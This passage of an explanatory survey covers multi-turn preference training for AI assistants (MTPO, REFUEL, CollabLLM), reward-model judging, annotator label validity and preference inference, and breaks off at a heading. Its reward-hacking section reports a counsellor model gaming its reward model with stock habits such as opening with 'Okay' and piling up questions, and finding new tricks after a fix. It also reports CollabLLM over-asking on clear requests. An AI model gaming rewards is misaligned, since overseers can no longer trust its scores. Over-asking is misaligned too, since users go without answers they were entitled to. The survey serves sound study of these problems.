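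Developers could measure each reply's contribution directly by trying several replies at every point and continuing the conversation from each one. Two replies at each of ten points would produce 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, rules this out because it takes too much computation. It also avoids training a second model to estimate future rewards, since errors in those estimates can build up over a long conversation. Instead, it combines an immediate reward for each reply with the rewards that follow. *EIBench* gets its immediate rewards with almost no extra work, because its simulated user already has an emotional state that changes after every reply.

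Scoring every reply solves only part of the problem, because a reply's score may not reflect how much it helped later replies. If Dana gets the right recipe after answering the assistant's question, the recipe will score well, but the question should share the credit because it made the recipe possible. *TCPO* (2026) assumes that every reply has a score and addresses how to convert those scores into credit.

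### Practising on other models' conversations

When developers unroll a multi-turn dataset, the assistant's turns in each history come from the model used to collect the data. Once deployed, the new model instead continues conversations containing its own earlier replies. This mismatch is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

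A model trained on HH-RLHF, for instance, is trained to continue conversations between people and Anthropic's 2022 models. If the new model tends to give long, confident guesses, it gets little training in how to respond after one of its own guesses turns out wrong. Low error on the training data doesn't guarantee that it will handle these cases well, because the data contain few of them.

Collecting fresh replies doesn't fully solve the problem either. Developers can have the current model write two new replies to an old history and label those, which makes the replies on-policy, but the history still comes from an earlier conversation that the current model didn't take part in. To remove the mismatch, the current model has to write the earlier assistant turns too, so a person or a program has to play the user.

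### MTPO: comparing finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters shouldn't have to choose between a direct answer and a clarifying question, because nobody can tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), learns only from comparisons between two finished conversations with the same opening.

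1. The current policy holds two conversations from one opening.
2. A preference model, trained in advance on labelled pairs of conversations, estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first to the second.
3. A value model estimates, at each point in a conversation, how likely the finished conversation is to win.
4. Training makes replies more probable if they led to a better result than the value model expected, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

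The preference model takes both conversations as input and doesn't have to score each one separately, so it can represent circular preferences. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO reaches it in a simplified setting where the algorithm can store a separate entry for every possible history.

The other conversation in each comparison starts from the opening, so it may not share the history that led to a given reply. A reply at the tenth turn therefore has to do well against conversations that diverged at the second turn. Turn-level labels don't include such comparisons.

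To test the method, the team built a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher has to explain a topic to a student without knowing how that student learns best, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example conversations and supplied the preference labels. Small language models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, were then trained to play the two parts. For comparison, the team trained other teacher models on labels that compared two replies at a single turn, where the judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation.

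With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the better of two versions of MTPO beat this single-turn training in 72% of comparisons for the smaller model and more than 90% for the larger one. Ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on finished conversations beat single-turn training 55% of the time for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one. So for the smaller model, most of the gain came from the new algorithm, and comparing whole conversations instead of single replies added little.

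In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO, using only preferences between conversations, averaged a reward of 58.6. Reinforcement learning averaged 58.4 when it used the actual price as the reward, and 53.2 when it used a reward model trained on the same preferences.

No person judged any of these conversations. Shani and colleagues say that the aim in Education Dialogue was to match Gemini's preferences. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can learn from conversation-level comparisons, but it can't show that people would like the result.

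Dana's biscuits also show a weakness in these comparisons, which record which conversation was better but not by how much. The conversation with the guess narrowly beats the one with the question when the guess is right (1 to 0.9) and loses badly when it's wrong (0.2 to 0.9). A perfectly reliable judge who sees one pair at a time will pick each side half the time, so the labels show no preference, although the question is worth 0.3 more on average. If shortbread were 60% likely to be right, the labels would favour the guess, even though its average value would be only 0.68. Real people are less consistent when two options are close, which would shift the labels somewhat towards the question. But a method that maximises the chance of winning, as MTPO does, will guess too often unless the labels also record the size of the difference.

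### REFUEL: learning from differences in reward

REFUEL, the method in Gao and colleagues' paper, uses the size of the difference. It has a reward model score whole conversations and works as follows:

1. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The algorithm picks one of the assistant's replies at random, goes back to the history before it, and has the policy write a different reply and finish the conversation again.
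3. The reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. Training adjusts the policy so that the change in its relative preference for the two replies matches the difference in their rewards.

Call the two replies y and y′, and the two finished conversations c and c′. Write ℓ(y) for the logarithm of the new probability of y divided by the old one. The loss is

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[\ell(y)-\ell(y')\big]-\big[r(c)-r(c')\big]\Big)^2$$

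where η controls how far the policy moves in each round. The formula comes from the same cancellation as DPO. The difference between two final rewards is a noisy measure of the difference between the replies' values, but it is right on average.

For Dana's request, the conversation where the assistant asks scores 0.1 less than the one where it guesses if the guess is right, and 0.7 more if the guess is wrong. The average difference is +0.3, which equals the gap in value between asking and guessing. Training converges to this average because the loss is a squared error. With η = 1, one round multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by about 1.35.

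Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five exchanges. A larger Llama model played the user, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the scores. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original model, and the figures are the trained models' win rates in per cent. The comparisons with REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of training on the model's own conversation histories.

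| What training optimised | Source of the histories | First exchange | Fifth exchange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last reply only | Dataset | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| The last reply only | The model itself | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any reply, by the final result | Dataset | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any reply, by the final result (REFUEL) | The model itself | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change alone adds about 2.7 points to the average, and the two together add about 5. The conventionally trained model does best in the first exchange and worst in the fifth, as covariate shift would predict. Each win rate comes from 500 conversations, so chance alone moves it by about two points either way, and none of the smaller gaps is reliable on its own. Still, training on the model's own histories also raised the average with two other algorithms.

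REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also beat Llama 3.1 70B by three to four points in the fourth and fifth exchanges, although the larger model was well ahead in the first two and on average.

A second experiment took human-written questions, in order, from existing datasets. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 80.2% for the best alternative. But these questions stayed the same whatever the assistant said, so the assistant would gain nothing by asking a question of its own.

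### CollabLLM: simulating what comes next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the idea directly to clarifying questions. They estimate a reply's value by having a language model play the user for a few more exchanges, then scoring the result. The simulated user is given a goal that the assistant isn't shown. The score is the sum of task success, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

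One of their cases closely resembles the biscuit example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code straight away, but the code also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. Reply B asks about such choices first. A model that judged helpfulness rated A higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of task completion, since A's code was wrong and B had none. After two or three simulated exchanges, B scored much higher.

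The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, and compared it with the original model prompted to ask questions. In simulated tests, the trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, up from 11.0% for the prompted model, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, up from 12.5%. On document writing, a measure of similarity to the target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% across the three tasks, but the absolute gains are a few points. An AI judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, by 46.3% on average, which is less surprising because the training reward included a similar rating.

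Unlike MTPO and REFUEL, CollabLLM was tested with real people. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document over at least eight exchanges with one of three anonymous assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% faster. Ratings rose later in the conversation with CollabLLM but fell with the untrained model. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

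The benefit seems real for writing, though people rated their documents immediately afterwards, and we can't tell from a single session whether they would tire of the questions. The training may also make a model ask too often. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. The extra questions would be worthwhile if wrong guesses did serious harm, but not if most requests were clear.

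All three methods use a simulated user to estimate the consequences of a reply, so the values they learn are accurate only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a real one.

### Does the training data have to be multi-turn?

If long conversations need special treatment, training on them ought to help. Two studies from 2026 reached different answers.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) first compared each model's reply to an ordinary question asked alone with its reply to the same question after up to seven related requests and answers. The question made sense without the earlier exchanges, so a model could do equally well by ignoring them, but most did worse. GPT-5 Chat, from OpenAI, gave the better reply after the earlier exchanges in only 40.2% of comparisons, and the open model Olmo 3 7B did so in 38.9%, where 50% would mean no loss.

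The researchers then made training data by having GPT-4.1 write extra user messages, either rewordings of an existing prompt or related questions, and placing them before that prompt. They added these conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B. GPT-4.1 also judged the results.

| Training | Win rate against its own single-turn replies | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
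| Supervised fine-tuning, original | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO on single-turn pairs only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| With 20,000 multi-turn conversations, some by another method | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Even 10,000 conversations closed much of the gap. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions and answering factual questions, but DPO mostly preserved both abilities. The team created the DPO pairs without human choices by treating a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker one's.

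Liu and colleagues found the opposite for tool use. They trained Qwen3-4B on either 700 single-turn examples or 700 multi-turn ones, then tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls software correctly. Before this training, the model scored 22.7% on multi-turn tasks. Its score fell to 20.2% with single-turn training and to 15.9% with multi-turn training. They suspect that the multi-turn examples were noisy, with small errors accumulating from step to step and some early steps that were treated as correct causing problems later.

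The experiment was small, with only one training run per model, so it can't establish that multi-turn data are useless. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the format of the conversation history moved multi-turn scores by 6 to 8 points, about as much as the training that lowered them. Format doesn't explain the drop, because they held it constant in this experiment.

The two studies are easy to reconcile because they tested different abilities with data of different quality. Neither tested the biscuit problem. In the *TURNWISE* training data, the stacked messages came from independent prompts, so no user reacted to what the assistant said. The data can teach a model to stay competent when there is a lot of text above the question, a weakness related to the way models lose track of instructions spread over several turns, but they contain no evidence about whether an earlier reply was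 a good idea. Longer examples help only if the histories and the rewards are right, as Gao and colleagues' results also suggest. In their second experiment, a version of REBEL that optimised whole conversations but started from the dataset's histories won 34.4% of comparisons on one dataset, while REFUEL won 79.6%.

### Judging long conversations

Learning from the outcomes of conversations requires a judge that can tell good ones from bad. Two recent benchmarks test whether judges can do this in counselling and tool use.

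In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each six sessions long. They used the original replies as the good answers and had language models write alternatives with subtle faults, such as devaluing the client or weakening their hope. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of these pairs and agreed with the intended choice 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

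The best reward model picked the good reply over one faulty reply 86.5% of the time, but ranked it above four faulty replies only 67.0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude from drops like this that pairwise tests overstate how well reward models work. Part of the drop is expected because the model has to win four comparisons instead of one. If it won each independently 86.5% of the time, it would win all four only 56% of the time. The drop is still a practical concern because a policy generates many replies during training, and it takes only one overrated reply for the policy to exploit the reward model.

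Reward models detected obvious misconduct, such as judging the client, more easily than harm that builds up, such as a gradual loss of motivation. The best model improved in later sessions. However, the models received summaries of earlier sessions instead of full transcripts, and they always compared two replies to the same history. *PRMB* tests whether a reward model can use a long history to judge the next reply, which is still a turn-level comparison.

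*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which does compare whole sequences. Each of its 1,171 pairs shows two complete attempts at a task, including the assistant's messages, its calls to software and the results. AI judges labelled the pairs, and people checked a sample. No model averaged above 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. Reading both attempts together makes the input about twice as long as scoring them separately, so a judge that does this reaches 32,000 tokens with shorter attempts.

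These errors would matter in ordinary conversation too. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the attempt that completed the original plan. They also tended to favour attempts that used more tools, even when a direct answer was better. A policy trained against judges like these would learn to use tools unnecessarily and to ignore changes to a request. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

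### Reward hacking over several turns

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its score without giving better replies. Multi-turn training would plausibly make this harder. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to replies that begin with "Okay". The habit is harmless in a single reply, but a reward model whose input includes earlier replies might lower the score when three in a row begin that way.

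Baldo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a model trained as a counsellor. During single-turn training, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%, and it had learned to ask several questions in one message. In the multi-turn version, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores.

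The policy still exploited the reward model when it was trained on its own conversations. Its scores on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, rose at first and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The policy used some of the same tricks, including piling up questions.

This is a weaker test of conversation-level rewards than it may appear, because the reward was still an average of judgements on single replies. If any full recipe in Dana's biscuit example scores 0.7 and a question scores 0.4, a conversation with a question and then a recipe averages 0.55, while one with a wrong recipe and then the right one averages 0.7. Guessing still earns a higher reward than asking. The model trained on its own histories, but nobody had labelled which whole conversations were better.

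Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original training set of about 30,000. The new pairs contrasted good replies with ones showing the known tricks. Accuracy on the test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy learned to exploit the new reward model too, mostly with different tricks.

Their own method worked better. Every few steps of training, a language model reads a sample of the policy's replies, looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for them. With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in both single-turn and multi-turn training. The method can only catch a habit once it has appeared in several replies, so the policy can always gain some reward from a new habit before it is penalised.

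## When a label does not express a settled preference

Methods that learn from labels, whether on single replies or whole conversations, assume that people's choices reflect their preferences. But an annotator who must choose between two replies will pick one even without preferring either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's labels. Their subject is *measurement validity*, or whether a measurement captures what it should.

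### Three assumptions

In their account, RLHF depends on three assumptions: people hold preferences about the replies they judge, the labelling task captures those preferences, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal.

Many researchers already dispute the assumption about combining answers, because disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on the other two assumptions. If a person had no preference to begin with, no method of combining labels will recover one.

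They think the assumptions sometimes hold. When one reply is clearly better, most people probably prefer it, and the label probably records that preference. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where an annotator may never have considered the question before and may interpret "appropriate" or "helpful" differently from other annotators.

### Four kinds of answer

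Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, and each shows one person's slider scores for the same reply to the same message.

| Kind | Where the answer comes from | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
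| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The task or the person's attention failed | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, perhaps not a firm one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

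A non-attitude can be hard to distinguish from a constructed preference. The answer about Kanye West could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, so the two scores may reflect which view came to mind. Nobody has suggested a comparable reason for scoring a greeting at both 10 and 100.

Consistent labels can misrepresent preferences too. If Dana takes "helpful" to mean quick to use and another annotator takes it to mean thorough, each will answer consistently but they will often disagree, even though they might want the same thing from an assistant. Clearer instructions would solve this, but a personalised model for each annotator would not.

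### Answers without opinions

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he published an analysis of interviews in which Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Converse found that answers in the first and second interviews predicted answers in the third equally well. If people had been changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted an extreme model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If this model held for the typical question, only about 30% of people would have had an opinion, since 30% plus half of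 the remaining 70% gives 13 in 20.

Other scholars objected that people have stable "true attitudes", which survey questions measure badly, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, traced it to errors in individual survey items, which they reduced by averaging many items on the same subject. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) summarise the result as showing that stable opinions are widespread, at least on broad issues.

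This is somewhat encouraging for RLHF, because a reward model also learns from many related comparisons. If Dana usually likes short replies, her choices across hundreds of pairs should reveal it, even if many of them are careless. Averaging helps much less with an unusual request that appears only once in the data.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in 1995 showing that people often form a preference while answering. In one, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

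- **Safe bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

In one experiment, people considered a safe bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. They split about evenly when choosing between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the amount to be won when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Sceptical economists tried to eliminate this reversal, and succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

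In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic explains that when people choose, they give more weight to whichever quality seems most important, partly because that makes the choice easy to justify.

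Labels could also depend on whether people are asked to compare replies or score them. Someone might choose the more careful of two replies but give the livelier one a higher score. People compare replies more consistently than they score them, but even consistent comparisons may not match the scores people would give.

### The evidence in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people's ratings are unstable by looking for cases where someone had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They measured how similar two prompts were with a small language model, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of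 similar pairs.

Similar prompts are a poor basis for this test. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same reply. In the other 71, people used the slider as intended, giving different scores to different replies. This problem may affect the 56% figure even more. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, and four replies to an opening message make six pairs, so pairing rival replies to the same message would produce close to that total. If that is where the pairs come from, most of these inconsistencies only show that people liked one reply more than another.

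The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 pairs of inconsistent ratings given to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Even in these pairs, a rating may depend on the reply shown beside it. A greeting might score 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer greeting. After the first exchange, PRISM also shows two replies from the same model, which can be identical, so both ratings in some pairs may have been given at the same time.

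The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a plausible preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from the method. Since they classified only inconsistent cases, they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful in four of these pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair is about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor. One version mentions "ignoring alarms", and the other mentions maximising power output. People rated the "ignoring alarms" version 15 points more harmful on average, so many of them evidently didn't think the requests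 were the same.

The pair about finding weaknesses in an app is more convincing. The two versions had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences ran in both directions and cancelled out, as we would expect if people's judgements were unstable.

### Filtering out the inconsistent half

The paper also reports what happens when developers filter annotators, using another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each person's ratings varied within each PluriHarms theme, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

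The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the shift that the abstract attributes to filtering.

The team also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 flips for panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 for panels drawn from the less consistent half, both compared with panels drawn from everyone.

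It is much less clear that filtering leaves better judges. Suppose one person gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 90 to a request for methods but 20 to a question about warning signs. The second person looks inconsistent because their scores vary more within the theme, but they may have read the prompts more carefully. Their average is also lower, so inconsistency could be linked to leniency even if everybody had firm opinions.

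Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting improves the resulting reward model. Until someone tests this, a developer who drops the less consistent half of annotators will probably get a stricter model but can't be sure it will be more accurate.

### When variable choices still carry information

Economists have a standard way to learn from choices that vary, called a *random-utility* model. It assumes that the value someone puts on an option has a fixed part and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. Bradley and Terry's formula is consistent with this model. If a person picks A over B 75% of the time, the formula scores A 1.10 higher than B, which is a reasonable description of a moderate preference.

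Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defence for many constructed preferences. If people find a neutral answer balanced on some occasions and evasive on others, the average is a fair guide to how they will receive it. The defence works when the model should learn from the considerations that change, and when these come up about as often in real use as they did during labelling. It fails when choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the replies or a change in wording.

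They also object that random-utility models can't tell a weak preference from no preference at all. For training, though, pure guessing is the more manageable problem. Suppose reply A really deserves a score 1.0 higher than B. Careful annotators then choose A 73.1% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, A wins

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.685$$

of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of log(0.685/0.315), or about 0.78. The gap is smaller but A still comes out ahead.

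Now suppose that the same fifth of labels always go to the longer reply, and that A is shorter.

| True gap in favour of A | Learned gap if a fifth of labels are coin flips | Learned gap if a fifth always go to the longer reply, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 3.0 | 1.83 | 1.16 |

Labels chosen at random don't change which reply is preferred more often on average, so the model will learn the right order with enough labels. But a bias towards length reverses the order when the longer reply is only slightly worse, and collecting more labels then reinforces the error.

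Random labels do some harm because they shrink the reward gaps a model learns, especially the large ones. If a fifth of labels are random, even a perfect reply wins only 90% of the time, so the model can't learn a gap larger than 2.2. If people guess more often about political neutrality than about spelling, neutrality will also count for too little in the reward. A developer who knows how often people guess can include that rate in the formula to correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. A bias shared by most annotators is harder to correct because someone has to notice it first.

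### When people want different things

People with settled preferences can still disagree, and a single reward model can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposing preferences from one population with a slight preference. If 60% of people always prefer a brief reply and 40% always prefer a detailed one, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of brevity. Policy training then exaggerates the majority's preference. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, a model that initially wrote brief replies half the time would write them about 98% of the time, even though every label from the other 40% was accurate.

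The reward model would also learn a reward difference of 0.41 if everyone picked the brief reply 60% of the time, or if 20% of people firmly wanted brevity and the rest were guessing. But the best policy is not the same in every case. A brief default works well if people lean towards brevity or if most of them don't mind. It works badly if users are split into two camps with settled preferences, so the assistant then needs to find out which kind of user it has.

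Asking each person about the same pair twice would separate these cases. People in two settled camps would repeat their choice every time, while those with a slight lean would do so 52% of the time. If 20% had firm views and the rest guessed, 60% of all choices would be repeated. This is one reason to include repeated items in a dataset. However, as Zaller and Feldman point out about surveys, two rounds can't distinguish a guess from a real change of mind.

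### Ties and strength of preference

A rating scale without a tie option forces annotators who see no difference between two responses to pick one anyway. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that includes a tie with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early models, which has no middle option. Most developers then reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

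Recording ties would show which pairs people couldn't choose between, but a tie can mean that both replies are equally good or that the annotator has no opinion. A separate "don't know" option would help distinguish these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding such an option greatly changed the pattern of answers.

In PRISM, the problem of labels that don't express a settled preference matters more after the first exchange, because the later replies are so alike that many choices between them may be close to guesses.

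Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, explain what strength of preference would add. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking. Their method estimates strength from indirect signs, such as how quickly a person chose or how many annotators agreed. Quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences, but some people are quick at everything, so the method works in three steps:

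1. Group comparisons that are similar in other ways, for example those by the same annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score every time, with larger gaps for the faster choices.

When a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times.

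Those response times were simulated to follow preference strength. With real annotators, the quickest choice may come from someone who didn't read the replies, and the method would treat it as a strong preference. Long replies also take longer to read, even when the choice is clear. Using agreement between annotators instead avoids the timing problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues report gains from it with language models. But a 60:40 split between two camps looks like a weak preference even if everyone involved feels strongly.

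### What people say they want and what they rate highly

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to check whether what people say they want matches how they rate replies. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored 29,347 first replies from 21 models.

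Reply length, which was not in the survey, had the strongest influence on the scores. A reply one standard deviation longer than the competing replies scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, after controlling for the model and the reply's other features. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores.

Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names to measure factuality. People who said a quality was important didn't reward the matching feature noticeably more. The researchers then used other participants' ratings of each model on that quality. This time priorities and ratings matched, and people who cared about creativity gave somewhat higher scores to models that others found creative. The priorities do seem to mean something, but the effect was under one point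 for a typical difference in priorities and in models, far less than the effect of length.

Specific requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and for a longer one from 24%, although their method missed most requests. The typical reply was only 57 words long, so the balance between the two kinds of request could easily be different with today's assistants.

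Participants also differed in how much they liked length. On average, one standard deviation of extra length raised a score by 0.23 of a person's usual spread in ratings, and the standard deviation of this effect across participants was 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of participants would have preferred shorter replies, other things being equal.

Those people were hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and estimates of someone's taste for length from one half of their conversations barely matched estimates from the other half. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted 65.8% of the time which of two replies a person would score higher. Adding the most useful personal information, people's written feedback on their other conversations, raised its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

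## Inferring a user's preferences from a long dialogue

Someone who uses an assistant for months gives it far more evidence of their preferences than a PRISM participant gave in a few conversations. By Dana's hundredth request, the history contains her corrections, her choices and many remarks about her life, and the assistant has to estimate from these what she wants now. Models often do this badly, even when a user has stated a preference outright and never changed it.

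### Four steps that can fail

Suppose Dana mentions, while asking for help with an apology, that she left a friend's party early because of the jazz. Weeks later she asks what to do on a weekend in New Orleans, a city famous for jazz. To make use of her remark, the assistant has to:

1. notice that it is evidence about her taste;
2. interpret it, since she might dislike jazz, loud music or just that band;
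3. remember it when the new request arrives;
4. apply it in the right context, by leaving jazz clubs out of her weekend but not out of her nephew's essay on the 1920s.

A failure at any of these steps could produce a list of jazz clubs, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

Write θ for what Dana wants, her latent preference. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible θ after reading the history:

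$$P(\theta \mid h)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{t}P(u_t \mid \theta, h_t)$$

Here h is the whole history, $u_t$ is one of Dana's messages and $h_t$ is everything before it. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one. P(θ), the prior, is how common the preference is among users in general. The best reply to her new request has the highest average value, with each possible preference weighted by its probability. Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows how much anyone could learn from the history.

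### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose users who dislike long answers complain about 30% of them and stay silent after the other 70%, while users who like long answers complain about 10% and stay silent after 90%. A new user, Dana, is equally likely to be either type. Each time she stays silent after a long answer, the odds that she dislikes them fall by a factor of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. After five silences, the odds are 0.28 to 1, a probability of 22%. If she then complains, the odds triple (0.3/0.1), but the probability rises only to 46%.

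Leaning towards long answers just after a complaint about one can be reasonable, because either kind of user could easily complain once in six answers. The chance is 30% for a user who dislikes long answers and 35% for one who likes them. If Dana does dislike them, she will have to read about 20, on average, before the probability that she dislikes them reaches 95%.

These figures depend on assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

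| Assumption | Chance of dislike after five silences | After one complaint as well |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds at the start, independent messages | 22% | 46% |
| The five silences share one cause and count as one | 44% | 70% |
| Politeness halves both complaint rates, to 15% and 5% | 36% | 63% |
| Only 10% of users dislike long answers | 3% | 9% |

Messages from one person are correlated. If Dana was in a hurry all evening, her five silences are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and an assistant that multiplies them as if they were independent will be overconfident. Polite users hide dissatisfaction, so each silence is weaker evidence. They also complain less often, and it takes about 40 long answers to reach 95%. The last row assumes that most people like long answers, a default that a model could learn from pooled preference labels. With that prior, it is reasonable to keep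 giving long answers after one complaint.

### Preferences that users state outright

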